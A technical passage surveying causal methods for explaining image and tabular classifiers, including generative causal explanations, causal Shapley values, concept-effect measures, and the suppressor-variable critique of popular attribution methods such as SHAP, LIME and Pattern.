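where C is the mutual information between α and Ŷ, D scores how closely the generated data resemble the real data, and λ sets the weight of that resemblance. Without D, the method could find factors that change the prediction dramatically by producing images unlike any in the dataset.

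In the X-ray example, C distinguishes between two maps that D does not. Suppose α is a fair coin toss and β equals 1 with probability 0.2. One map sets the hospital marker to α and makes the opacity agree with α unless β = 1. The other sets the opacity to α and makes the marker agree with α unless β = 1. Both reproduce the distribution of real films exactly, so D is the same for both. But the classifier uses only the marker, so C is 1 bit for the first map and about 0.28 bits for the second, and the method selects the first. Even with the first map, changing α changes the opacity as well as the marker, because the two are correlated in real films.

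For images, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder estimates the factors from an image, and the decoder, which serves as g, rebuilds the image from the factors. D is a lower bound on the probability the model assigns to the real images.

To estimate C, the program draws a value of α, combines it with many random values of β, generates an image from each combination and averages the classifier's probabilities. It repeats this for other values of α and measures how much the averages differ. In the main experiments, each training step used 100 values of α with 25 values of β for each, which required 2,500 generated images per step, or 20 million over 8,000 steps. Training also requires the gradient of the classifier's probabilities with respect to its input, so the classifier is a black box only in a limited sense.

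The user has to choose K, L and λ. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. Start with no causal factors and train for fidelity alone. Add noncausal factors until the fidelity stops improving, which fixes the total number of factors.
2. Convert one noncausal factor into a causal factor. Raise λ until the fidelity is close to its value from the first step.
3. Repeat the conversion until C stops increasing, and use the settings from just before it levelled off.

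The procedure searches for the most influential factors that satisfy a fidelity constraint. It leaves room for judgement, and Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'* had to decide for themselves what counted as levelling off or coming close. They counted a value as close if it was within a 5% margin of the target, or if it was nearer the target than the next value.

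### A linear classifier

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues work out what the objective does for a simple classifier. The data X follow a standard normal distribution in N dimensions, spreading equally in every direction. The classifier's probability for class 1 is

p(Ŷ = 1 | x) = σ(aᵀx),

where σ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The decision boundary is the flat surface where aᵀx = 0, and the vector a, called its normal, points straight across it. The generative map is also linear:

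g(α, β) = w_α α + W_β β + ε,

with one causal factor, N − 1 noncausal factors and a little independent noise ε of variance γ < 1. The vector w_α is the direction in which α moves the data, and the columns of W_β are the directions for β. All these directions have length √(1 − γ).

For any λ > 0, the objective is greatest when w_α points along a and the β directions are perpendicular to a and to one another. The causal factor then moves data straight across the boundary, and the other factors move it parallel to the boundary.

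The proof starts by splitting the mutual information into

I(α; Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ | α),

where H(Ŷ) is the uncertainty about the prediction and H(Ŷ | α) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know α. The generated data are symmetric around the boundary, so each class has probability ½ whatever the directions. H(Ŷ) is therefore constant, and maximising the influence means minimising H(Ŷ | α). Averaging over β and the noise gives

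p(Ŷ = 1 | α) = σ( α aᵀw_α / √(1 + aᵀW_βW_βᵀa + γ‖a‖²) ).

The further this probability is from ½, the less uncertainty remains. For any nonzero α and a fixed length of w_α, the probability is furthest from ½ when w_α is parallel to a, which maximizes the magnitude of the numerator, and every β direction is perpendicular to a, which minimizes the denominator. This arrangement also provides the perpendicular directions of length √(1 − γ) that fidelity requires, so it optimizes both terms whatever the value of λ.

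For instance, in two dimensions with a = (2, 0), almost no noise, and w_α along a, the probability of class 1 at α = 1 is σ(2), or about 0.98. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees leaves the data distribution unchanged but reduces this probability to about 0.79, because β now moves data across the boundary too.

### The "and" classifier

Influence and fidelity can also conflict. The second classifier gives class 1 a high probability only when the data lie on the positive side of two perpendicular boundaries:

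p(Ŷ = 1 | x) = σ(a₁ᵀx) σ(a₂ᵀx).

In two dimensions, class 1 occupies the upper right quarter of the plane. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use two causal factors and no noncausal ones. The prediction changes most along the diagonal, where both terms of the product rise together, so the influence term turns both factors towards the diagonal. But if both point that way, the generated data lie close to one line, while the real data spread over the plane, so the fidelity term moves the two directions apart.

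When λ is small, both factors point along the diagonal. As λ grows, they turn away from it on opposite sides and become closer to perpendicular. A user who chose a small λ would see two almost identical factors and might conclude that the classifier uses a single property. With a larger λ, the factors represent the data better but each has less influence. No value of λ is neutral, so the explanation depends on the user's choice of λ as well as on the classifier.

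### Tests on digits and clothes

The image experiments used 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images and classifiers with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. These were common test cases in 2020 and far simpler than most practical image tasks. The first classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s in the MNIST dataset, with 99.6% accuracy on test images. The selection procedure gave K = 1, L = 7 and λ = 0.05.

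Changing the causal factor gradually turned a 3 into an 8 and changed the prediction, but kept the slant and thickness of the strokes. Changing the noncausal factors altered features like slant and thickness but not the prediction. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues contrasted these sequences with heat maps from four other methods, including a version of SHAP. A heat map can mark the pixels where an 8 closes its loops, but it can't show whether the classifier responds to the loops or to the thickness of the strokes there.

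Another test, with the digits 1, 4 and 9, had two causal and two noncausal factors. As the first causal factor increased, the left branch of a 4 gradually closed to form the loop of a 9, while the stem stayed still. With finer steps, a viewer could see roughly where the classifier's output changed.

The experiment used a classifier with 95.2% test accuracy on T-shirts, dresses and coats from the Fashion-MNIST collection. With K = 2, L = 4 and λ = 0.05, the measured information flow to the prediction was large for the two causal factors and small for the four noncausal ones. This mostly confirms that training succeeded, since the objective rewards influence from α.

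The second measure was less closely tied to the objective. For each validation image, the researchers replaced one factor with a random value, rebuilt the image with the autoencoder and checked the classifier's accuracy. They compared this with its accuracy on images rebuilt without replacing a factor, to separate the effect of the replacement from any damage due to rebuilding. Replacing a causal factor reduced accuracy substantially, while replacing a noncausal factor barely affected it.

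The measures ranked the causal factors differently. A NeurIPS reviewer of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked why replacing the second causal factor lowered accuracy less than replacing the first, even though the second had the higher information flow. Information flow measures any change in the classifier's probabilities on generated images, while accuracy measures agreement with the true label on real ones. A change that corrects a wrong prediction raises accuracy, although it is just as much an effect on the classifier. Comparing the new prediction with the old one would have been a better fit for the rule about explaining Ŷ.

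The information flow also indicates how much of the classifier's behaviour the causal factors capture. In the clothing experiment, I(α; Ŷ) was 1.03 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits, and the maximum for three classes is log 3, or about 1.10 nats. Knowing α therefore leaves at most 0.07 nats, or about 0.1 bits, of uncertainty about the classifier's output. The error rate of the best guess cannot exceed half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so α predicts the output with an error rate below 5%. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use this bound to certify that the generative model is large enough. The bound applies to generated images, so its relevance to real images depends on the generative model's fidelity.

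A smaller generative model showed why that condition matters. With 8 filters in each convolutional layer instead of 64, the autoencoder could not reach satisfactory influence and fidelity at the same time. Its causal and noncausal factors still worked roughly as intended, but the generated images looked much less like real clothes.

Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the method independently, because the published code did not run at first, and confirmed its main results on both image collections. They then applied it to a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 84% accuracy, but it failed to separate causal from noncausal factors. One difficulty was that the decoder tended to ignore the factors when generating text. They trained the text generator first and fine-tuned it for explanation afterwards, because doing both at once would have required too much computation.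 They attribute the failure to the complexity of fine-tuning, and one student project cannot establish that the method is unsuitable for text. The project does show that the method can be hard to transfer even though it is compatible with many classifiers in principle.

### What the NeurIPS reviewers disputed

The conference published four anonymous reviews of the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. The meta-reviewer called it borderline, although all four reviewers leaned towards acceptance after discussion. They generally praised the writing and the simplicity of the method, and two raised their scores. They mainly objected to the paper's use of the word "causal".

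One reviewer of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper objected that all the latent factors are root nodes, which makes interventions and most other causal inference techniques trivial. Another considered the equality of information flow and mutual information more an observation than a result. A third suggested calling the factors "informative", since readers might expect a causal explanation to uncover causal relations among the features.

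The mathematics is indeed short, but it is useful because the graph gives the conditions under which a measure of association also measures influence, and a reader can check whether those conditions hold. The objection is stronger against the impression that the method discovers causal structure, because the method assumes the structure of the graph and learns only the map g and the factors within the graph.

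A statistical measure of association can measure causal influence in this graph, although a fourth reviewer maintained, even after reading the response, that it never can. One requirement that Janzing and colleagues proposed in 2013 is that when the true graph consists only of an arrow from one variable to another, the strength of the arrow should equal their mutual information. All the dependence between the variables then comes from the influence of the first on the second. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues accept that mutual information is generally correlational, and state that the causal reading depends on their modelling decisions. They can defend those decisions within the generative model, because they draw the factors independently and can change each one. The proof does not address whether a factor corresponds to a real cause of the data.

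The reviewers' practical objections are harder to answer. The factors have no names, so a user has to look at a series of generated pictures and guess what changed. This works for the loops of an 8, but one reviewer doubted that it would work when the viewer doesn't already know which differences matter. Another pointed out that explaining a classifier of large, varied photographs might require a generative model about as large as the classifier. The experiments used at most two causal factors, so they provide no evidence about a classifier that relies on dozens.

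O'Shaughnessy and colleagues address some of these points in the published paper. The capacity certificate helps a user tell whether the generative model is too small, though it doesn't reduce the resources a large one needs. Because training data may be confidential, they allow the explanation to use any dataset, and it then describes the aspects of that dataset that matter to the classifier. They also acknowledge that explaining one neural network with another may give an incomplete picture or false reassurance, and name clearer factors as a goal for future work.

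### What later researchers kept and changed

*Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021) keeps the autoencoder and information flow, and repeats the argument that information flow captures nonlinear influence better than the average causal effect. It replaces the continuous factors with binary concepts, each either present or absent, so a user can compare two versions of an image instead of interpreting a gradual change. The program still doesn't name the concepts it finds.

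*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) examines a different measure, causal information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty about an outcome when one intervenes on a variable. It can differ from information flow. In Ay and Polani's coin example, Z is always 0 until someone sets A, after which it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The intervention adds one bit of uncertainty, so the gain is −1 bit while the information flow is zero. But in the graph with independent latent factors, both measures reduce to the mutual information between α and Ŷ, so switching measures would not change the explanation.

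*Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) adds named and unobserved attributes to the graph. Together they determine the latent values, which determine the image and then the prediction. This lets users describe explanations in terms of the named attributes, but somebody has to have named them. *OCCAM* (2026) removes named concepts directly from the image instead of treating latent factors as causes. It needs only the classifier's output scores, not the gradients that the 2020 method requires.

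## Graphs that add causal relations among features or concepts

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues treat their latent factors as independent, so changing one factor never changes another. Features of real objects are rarely independent. For example, as people age, their hair turns grey and many start to wear glasses. A classifier that estimates age from photographs may respond to all these changes, so an explanation that ages a face but keeps the hair brown can understate how much a person's age affects the prediction.

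A richer graph adds arrows among the features or concepts that precede the input. The variable to explain is still the prediction Ŷ, and the classifier is still the mechanism that produces it.

Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, describe how to use such a graph for images. They ask, for example, whether a classifier that labelled a face "woman" would have changed its output if the person had had a beard. To answer this, they first infer the noise terms of the structural causal model from the observed face, which preserves whatever is particular to that person. They then intervene on the beard variable and recompute the variables it affects. An image generator turns the new values into pictures, which the classifier then labels.

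Other researchers use "counterfactual" for an image similar to the original that receives a different prediction. Parafita and Vitrià object that a search for such an image can change features that only correlate with the real cause, so someone comparing the two images may credit the wrong feature.

Bjøru and colleagues give a better argument for the richer graph. Suppose age is the only concept in the graph, so all its influence on the prediction is direct. If we add grey hair and glasses, part of that influence runs through them. If we add every visible feature that age affects, no direct influence remains. The classifier, the photographs and the total effect of age are the same in all three cases. An explanation that holds the other concepts fixed captures only the direct effect, so it depends on which concepts the analyst included.

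This argument is weaker for tables, where the columns determine the list of inputs and it makes sense to ask what happens if one entry changes and the others do not.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues apply the richer graph to tables. They define the value of a set of features T as

v(T) = E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)].

In Janzing and colleagues' graph, the intervention changes the entries that the algorithm receives. Heskes and colleagues start from the same formula, but their intervention changes the features in the world, so setting the season to winter lowers the expected temperature. The value v(T) then averages the classifier's output over winter temperatures.

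Consider a chain X₁ → X₂ in which both features average zero and the expected value of X₂ is ax₁ when X₁ = x₁. The prediction function reads only the second feature, f(x₁, x₂) = bx₂. On the input-only graph, setting X₁ does not affect X₂, so v({1}) = 0. With the causal arrow, v({1}) = abx₁. On both graphs v(∅) = 0 and v({2}) = v({1, 2}) = bx₂. The causal Shapley values are then

φ₁ = ½[abx₁ − 0] + ½[bx₂ − bx₂] = ½abx₁,

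φ₂ = ½[bx₂ − 0] + ½[bx₂ − abx₁] = bx₂ − ½abx₁.

On the input-only graph the scores are φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = bx₂. Both pairs add up to the prediction.

For example, suppose f predicts bicycle rentals relative to the average day. X₁ is the usual temperature for the season and X₂ is the day's temperature, both in degrees above the annual average, with a = 1 and b = 100. On a mild winter day, x₁ = −10 and x₂ = 0. The prediction is average, and both features score zero with the input-only graph. With the causal graph, the season scores −500 and the temperature +500, because winter reduces rentals but the day is unusually warm for winter.

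Heskes and colleagues compare four causal relations that could produce the same correlation between the two features. The table shows the score of X₁, which the prediction function does not use.

| Relation between the features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ affects X₂ | 0 | ½abx₁ | ½abx₁ |
| X₂ affects X₁ | 0 | ½abx₁ | 0 |
| A common cause affects both | 0 | ½abx₁ | 0 |
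| Each affects the other | 0 | ½abx₁ | ½abx₁ |

Only the causal scores depend on the relation. The last row describes a cycle rather than a DAG, and Heskes and colleagues treat its features as having reached an equilibrium. In the X-ray example, the opacity and the hospital marker share a cause but neither affects the other, so the opacity's causal score is 0, whereas conditioning gave it 0.15.

Heskes and colleagues also split each score into two parts. Suppose that we have already set the features in T, that feature j joins next, and that R contains the rest. The direct effect is the change in the expected output when xⱼ replaces the random Xⱼ while R keeps its distribution:

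E[f(x_T, xⱼ, X_R) | do(x_T)] − E[f(x_T, Xⱼ, X_R) | do(x_T)].

The indirect effect is the further change when the features in R respond to xⱼ:

E[f(x_T, xⱼ, X_R) | do(x_T, xⱼ)] − E[f(x_T, xⱼ, X_R) | do(x_T)].

Averaging over all joining orders gives the direct and indirect parts of the Shapley value. In the chain, X₁'s score is entirely indirect and X₂'s is entirely direct.

The split partly answers the objection that a feature the classifier never uses should score zero. The direct part of the season's score is zero, which shows a user that editing the season alone would not change the prediction. But the direct part of the temperature's score is +500 on the winter day, while its marginal score is zero. The split therefore does not recover the input-only explanation, and an auditor who wants to know how the algorithm uses each input still needs the marginal scores.

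### Partial orderings and the bicycle data

Analysts seldom know every arrow in a causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues ask them only to sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. For each group, the analyst also has to decide whether the correlation that earlier groups don't explain comes from a hidden shared cause or from the members affecting one another. Setting one member changes the others only in the second case.

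The two older kinds of Shapley value, marginal and conditional, are special cases of the causal kind. When all the features form one group, the causal scores equal the marginal ones if the features share a hidden common cause, and the conditional ones if the features affect one another.

Heskes and colleagues tried the method on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012, using a prediction model built from many decision trees. In their causal order, the long-term trend came first, then the season, then the weather. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted a little over 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal scores explained both predictions in much the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal scores credited both season and temperature, and so distinguished a day that was cool for October from one that was warm for December.

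An earlier variant, asymmetric Shapley values, counts only the orders of adding features in which causes come before their effects. On the bicycle data, it gave most of the credit to the season. Heskes and colleagues think the method may suit events with a clear order in time, but they show that its scores can be unstable. Suppose a network outputs 1 when two independent binary features differ. Each feature scores ¼ when the output is 1. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and ½, while the symmetric causal scores stay at ¼.

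The argument for causal scores is partly psychological. Heskes and colleagues argue that people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal in the circumstances, such as the usual temperature in December. They did not test their explanations on users but call for studies that would.

### The Causal Concept Effect

For images, the features worth relating are concepts. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, draw an arrow from each concept to the image and another from the image to the classifier's output. A dashed line between the concepts represents possible confounding by concepts outside the graph. The effect of a concept C that is either present or absent is

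CaCE(C, f) = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)].

This is the average causal effect, applied to a concept.

The dashed line matters because concepts often appear together. Goyal and colleagues imagine an image collection in which the presence of cars has a correlation of 0.8 with the presence of bicycles. A good classifier may recognise bicycles without using the cars, so editing out the cars would hardly change its output. A method based on correlation may still list cars as a reason for the label "bicycle".

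They tested this with a classifier that had to identify whether a bar was horizontal or vertical. Each image showed a single red or green bar. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Because they controlled how the images were made, they could change only the colour of each bar and compute the effect exactly. With enough training data, the classifier ignored colour, and the CaCE was zero. They compared this with TCAV, a method that finds a direction in a network's internal activations to represent a concept, then reports how often moving in that direction raises the score of a class. TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. When colour and orientation were unrelated in the training data, both methods gave zero.

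The test shows that confounding can mislead a widely used method even when it doesn't mislead the classifier. In real photographs, concepts such as "doctor" or "bicycle" can't be changed as cleanly as colour, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. They report that the resulting estimates were close to the true effects on several datasets, but warn that the autoencoder can confuse concepts, for example by adding cars when it should add bicycles.

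The definition of CaCE assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. The concepts may be correlated, but setting one never alters another, so CaCE leaves out any effect that runs through other listed concepts. The assumption cannot hold for mutually exclusive concepts.

### A causal model of the concepts

Bjøru and colleagues put arrows between the concepts. Their causal model describes how a set of named concepts z affect one another. A generator g then combines z with w, which stands for everything else in the image, and the classifier f labels the result:

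x = g(z, w), ŷ = f(x).

They assume that z and w are independent. Otherwise, changing a concept should also change w, and the generator would produce the wrong image.

This graph can represent Bjøru and colleagues' point that the input causes the prediction but rarely the true label. In their age example, the true label "young" is one of the concepts in z that cause the photograph. The photograph then causes the classifier's prediction, which may be wrong.

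Their main measure is the probability of sufficiency. Among cases with a given concept value and prediction, it is the probability that changing the concept would have produced a different prediction:

P(Ŷ = ŷ′ after do(z = z′) | z, ŷ).

For one photograph, the calculation uses the observed concepts to update the probabilities of the noise terms. It then changes the chosen concept and computes the probability of each resulting combination of concepts. Finally, it generates an image for each combination and adds up the probabilities of the combinations whose images change the classifier's label.

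Bjøru and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "gray hair" and "smiling". One classifier predicted whether a person was young. For people it had classified as young, the scores below give the probability that each change would make it classify them as old.

| Change | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Add gray hair | 0.318 |
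| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove makeup | 0.000 |
| Make the person old | 0.972 |

The score for gray hair was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women, a difference that might prompt a check for bias. But the generator produced poorer images when it added gray hair, and Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the changes in prediction.

Adding causal arrows between concepts changed the explanation of a classifier's prediction for one woman's photograph. The classifier still judged her young when the generator made her look old without adding gray hair or glasses, but judged her old when the generator also added either or both. A model with independent concepts gave a probability of 0 that making her old would change the prediction, while the causal model gave 0.121 because it allows age to cause gray hair or glasses.

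Across the whole group, the arrows made little difference to the score for age, which was 0.966 with independent concepts. They mattered more for a second classifier, which judged attractiveness. For young women without makeup whom it classified as unattractive, the probability that makeup would change the prediction was 0.410 with the causal model and 0.353 with independent concepts. The causal model includes the effect of makeup on the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows.

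TCAV gave very different results for the second classifier. Among women, it gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995, while their probability of sufficiency was 0.034. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts inflated the TCAV score. The two measures also capture different things, since a change can raise a class's score for almost every image without flipping many predictions. Nobody knows the true effects, so the comparison cannot show which method is more accurate.

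### Two methods from 2026

Two recent methods make causal claims about concepts without requiring a causal order among them. *OCCAM* changes the image, while Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, change representations inside a new network.

*OCCAM* uses a vision-language model to propose concepts and a segmentation program to locate them in the image. An inpainting program erases one concept at a time and fills the gap with plausible background. Each concept's score is how much the classifier's confidence in its original label falls when that concept is erased. In effect, the graph has an arrow from each concept's region of the image to the prediction and none between concepts, so erasing a road leaves the cars in place, even if cars would rarely appear without a road.

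On 15,380 photographs, erasing a concept reduced one standard classifier's confidence by an average of 47%, compared with 44% for an earlier method called CE-FAM. Erasing the most influential concept in each photograph reduced confidence by an average of 94%, compared with 84% for CE-FAM. In a separate test on five classifiers that match images to text, erasing the three most influential concepts lowered accuracy from 64–78% to 7–14%.

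Erasing a concept is a real intervention on the input, but the size of the erased area varies. In one class of birds, erasing "parrot" or "plumage" had a large effect, while erasing "beak" or "eye" had a small one. "Parrot" and "plumage" cover far more of the image, and the basic score does not adjust for area. *OCCAM* also combines the scores into a map of the classifier's concepts and says this map can reveal hidden causal relations between them. But the experiments measure only each concept's effect on the prediction, so they cannot show that one concept affects another.

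Rountree and colleagues use mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect on an outcome among the variables in between. Their system, CCW-Net, keeps the early layers of a trained network and adds a layer of named concepts and a new output layer. The graph is

X → Z → M → Ŷ,

where Z is the frozen network's last internal layer and M contains one representation per concept. Since no arrow bypasses M, every effect of the input on the output passes through the concepts. A separate term absorbs interactions between concepts, so the analyst does not have to order them.

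The main test measures the share of the effect on the output that passes through concepts that are present rather than absent. In an aircraft simulator, this share was 94.5% for CCW-Net and 50.0% for an earlier wrapper that recognised the concepts nearly as well, so accurate concept recognition does not guarantee that the output depends on the right concepts. Without its training for causal alignment, CCW-Net still reached 88.1%, so most of the gain came from its architecture. On photographs of 200 bird species, where neither model had that training, the share was 91.3% for CCW-Net and 41.6% for a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts first and derives the label from them.

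CCW-Net explains its own new output, not the original network's prediction. Rountree and colleagues train this output to match expert actions or true labels, and they limit their causal claims to effects inside the wrapper. One training term also penalises any change in output when an absent concept is switched on. Bjøru and colleagues' score for gray hair measures this kind of change. A wrapper that fully satisfied the term could not reproduce a classifier whose prediction changes to "old" when only gray hair is added.

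### Who supplies the graph, the words and the images

To add the extra arrows, Bjøru and colleagues used a program to find dependencies in the data and a language model to choose each arrow's direction, then overruled some of the results. Age and gender correlate in CelebA, for example, but they made the two independent in the graph because they considered the correlation an artefact of which photographs the dataset contains. They kept an arrow from gender to smiling, while conceding that social expectations might explain it.

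*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) automates more of this work. A search algorithm proposes a graph in which some links have no direction. A language model with access to relevant documents then directs or deletes those links. It answers each query ten times, and the most common answer is used. The resulting graph guides a new classifier, but the same procedure could supply a graph for explaining an existing one. The procedure makes a graph easier to obtain but doesn't guarantee that the graph is correct.

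The choice of concepts can also mislead. If two concepts occur together and the analyst names only one, the generator may change both, and the analyst may then attribute the effect of both to the named one. Bjøru and colleagues therefore warn against listing only the concepts that ought to matter, since that could hide the behaviour an audit should find. Rountree and colleagues measured a related problem in their aircraft simulator. Removing one of the four concepts reduced the share of the effect that passed through the included concepts from 97.3% to between 79.9% and 94.6%, depending on the concept removed. Mislabelling 10% of the data reduced it to 71.6%, although concept recognition accuracy hardly changed.

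A faithful generator has to change the chosen concepts and leave the rest of the image alone. Parafita and Vitrià point out that it needs the original photograph as a reference, because no list of concepts describes a face completely. It also cannot just minimise the difference between pixels, since the intended change may alter many of them. Bjøru and colleagues found that their own generator, which represented age only as "young" or "old", could make a middle-aged person look younger while adding an unrelated feature. The explanation would then attribute the effect of the age shift to that feature. They checked the images by eye and assumed that such errors were negligible in their examples.

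Bjøru and colleagues compute bounds on counterfactual probabilities instead of guessing the functions in the causal model. Suppose that 10% of young people and 30% of old people have gray hair, and that nothing confounds age and hair colour. We want the probability that a young person without gray hair would have it if old. The data do not determine this probability because they never include the same person at both ages under otherwise identical conditions. The probability is lowest if everyone who would be gray when young would also be gray when old. The other 20% of people who would be gray when old then come from the 90% who are not gray when young, which gives 20/90, or 22%. The probability is highest if no one who would be gray when young would be gray when old, which gives 30/90, or 33%. If we assume that ageing never removes gray hair, the probability is 22%.

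Bjøru and colleagues calculate such intervals by considering every set of functions that fits both the graph and the data. For the makeup example, the interval was 0.401 to 0.442, which excludes the 0.353 obtained by treating the concepts as independent. For the effect of age across the whole group, it was only 0.970 to 0.973. The intervals can be much wider for rare cases, sometimes from 0 to 1. Two models that fit the data equally well can then give opposite explanations with complete certainty. Even a narrow interval is reliable only if the arrows, the vocabulary and the generator are right.

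## The case for explaining the true label and the data

Every explanation so far has been of the prediction Ŷ. Haufe and colleagues argue that explaining the model function alone cannot do what most people want from an explanation. People use explanations to check and correct models, make scientific discoveries, and find out what to change. A radiologist may trust a cancer diagnosis if the explanation highlights the tissue she would have picked, and reject the model if the explanation highlights something unrelated to cancer. A geneticist hopes that highlighted genes are linked to the disease. A doctor who looks for treatments among the highlighted variables assumes that changing one would change the patient's risk of death, not just the model's estimate of it.

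All three assume that the highlighted features are related to the true label Y. Whether they are related depends on how the data arose, which nobody can determine from the function f.

Haufe and colleagues turn this assumption into a test, the statistical association property. A method has the property if every feature it scores as important is associated with the true label:

feature j scores as important ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent.

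The implication holds in only one direction, so a method may give a low score to a feature associated with Y. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary for the three purposes but not sufficient. For example, the opacity and the hospital marker in the X-ray case are both associated with the disease, so a method that credited the opacity would satisfy the property even though the classifier ignores the opacity.

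### Suppressor variables

A method fails the test if it assigns importance to a suppressor variable. This is a feature that is unrelated to the true label but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model compares each patient's pressure with the normal pressure for their age, so age affects the prediction even though age alone carries no information about who has the disease.

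In the causal graph Y → X₁ ← X₂, the label and the suppressor both affect X₁. Statisticians call X₁ a collider because two arrows meet there. Y and X₂ are independent but become dependent once we know X₁. For example, among patients with the same high blood pressure, the younger ones are more likely to have the disease, because age does not account for their readings.

Haufe and colleagues use two small examples. In Example A, Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

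X₁ = Y + H₁, X₂ = H₂,

where H₁ and H₂ are Gaussian noise with variances 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. X₂ is pure noise, but it helps to estimate the noise in X₁. The best estimate of H₁ is 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) × X₂, or about 1.012 X₂. The best classifier therefore subtracts 1.012 X₂ from X₁ and checks whether the result is positive. Rescaled to unit length, its weights are about 0.703 on X₁ and −0.711 on X₂, so the suppressor has the larger weight. Including it raises the accuracy from about 87% to 97%.

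Example B has no other noise. X₂ is independent of Y, and

X₁ = Y − X₂.

Adding the two features recovers Y exactly, so the best linear model is f = X₁ + X₂, with equal weights.

In both examples, the output is statistically independent of X₂ even though f depends on X₂. Haufe and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what people mean when they say a model "uses" a feature.

### Which methods score the suppressor

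*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that popular methods give in Example A. The table shows the scores from four of these methods for the values above. The methods use different scales, so the important point is whether X₂ scores zero.

| Method | What it measures | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of input | 0.70 | −0.71 |
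| Pixel flipping | Extra squared error when the feature's weight becomes zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | Extra squared error after shuffling the feature | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pattern | Covariance between feature and output | 0.91 | 0 |

The Pattern score for X₁ includes the variance due to the class, which the published formula omits. The omission does not affect the zero for X₂.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values also assign importance to the suppressor. So do integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, partial dependence plots and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. Counterfactual explanations have the same problem, because the smallest change that flips the prediction in Example A changes X₂ about as much as X₁.

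Like Pattern, M-plots and FIRM assign zero to X₂. M-plots show the average output among cases with a given feature value, and FIRM measures how much that average varies. A Shapley value based on explained variance also assigns zero to X₂, but only if the analyst does not refit the model for each subset of features. These methods all take account of correlations in the data.

A common check on an explanation is to remove or scramble the highlighted features and see whether the classifier gets worse. The suppressor X₂ passes this check in Example A, where shuffling it reduces accuracy from 97% to about 81%, which is lower than the accuracy of a classifier that ignores X₂. The drop correctly shows that f depends on X₂, but it would mislead someone looking for a cause or symptom of the disease.

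### Benchmarks with known answers

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2021) tested the methods on synthetic 8-by-8-pixel images. The class determined a faint pattern in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covered the whole image. The upper right corner therefore carried no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left.

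The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They counted a pixel as truly important if the class affected it. Their main measure was how well each method's scores separated these pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also measured precision among the highest-scoring pixels, to avoid penalising a method for omitting pixels that the classifier might not use.

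At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. Among the explanation methods, Pattern, FIRM and two neural-network versions of Pattern scored close to perfect, while LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave more importance to the upper right corner, which held only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which held only the signal.

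This benchmark favours explaining the true label and the data by design, much as the simulations of Janzing and colleagues favoured explaining the classifier. A good classifier uses the upper right corner, so a method that correctly reports this scores lower. The results show which methods can mislead a reader who wants to know about the class, but a low score does not show that a method misdescribes the classifier.

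The later XAI-TRIS benchmarks use larger images with shapes made of four squares. *EXACT* (2024) explains that smoothing the background noise makes pixels outside a shape correlate with pixels inside it, which turns the outside pixels into suppressors. Popular methods again highlighted these outside pixels.

### The Pattern methods

Haufe and others introduced Pattern in 2014 for linear models of brain-imaging data. It replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output:

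aⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, f(X)).

The weights describe how the model combines features to estimate the signal, while the covariance describes how the estimated signal shows up in each feature. In Example B, the output equals Y, which is independent of X₂, so a₂ = 0.

A drawback of the method is that Pattern can credit a feature that the classifier ignores. This can happen in the X-ray example because the covariance with the prediction is 0.25 for the hospital marker and 0.15 for the opacity.

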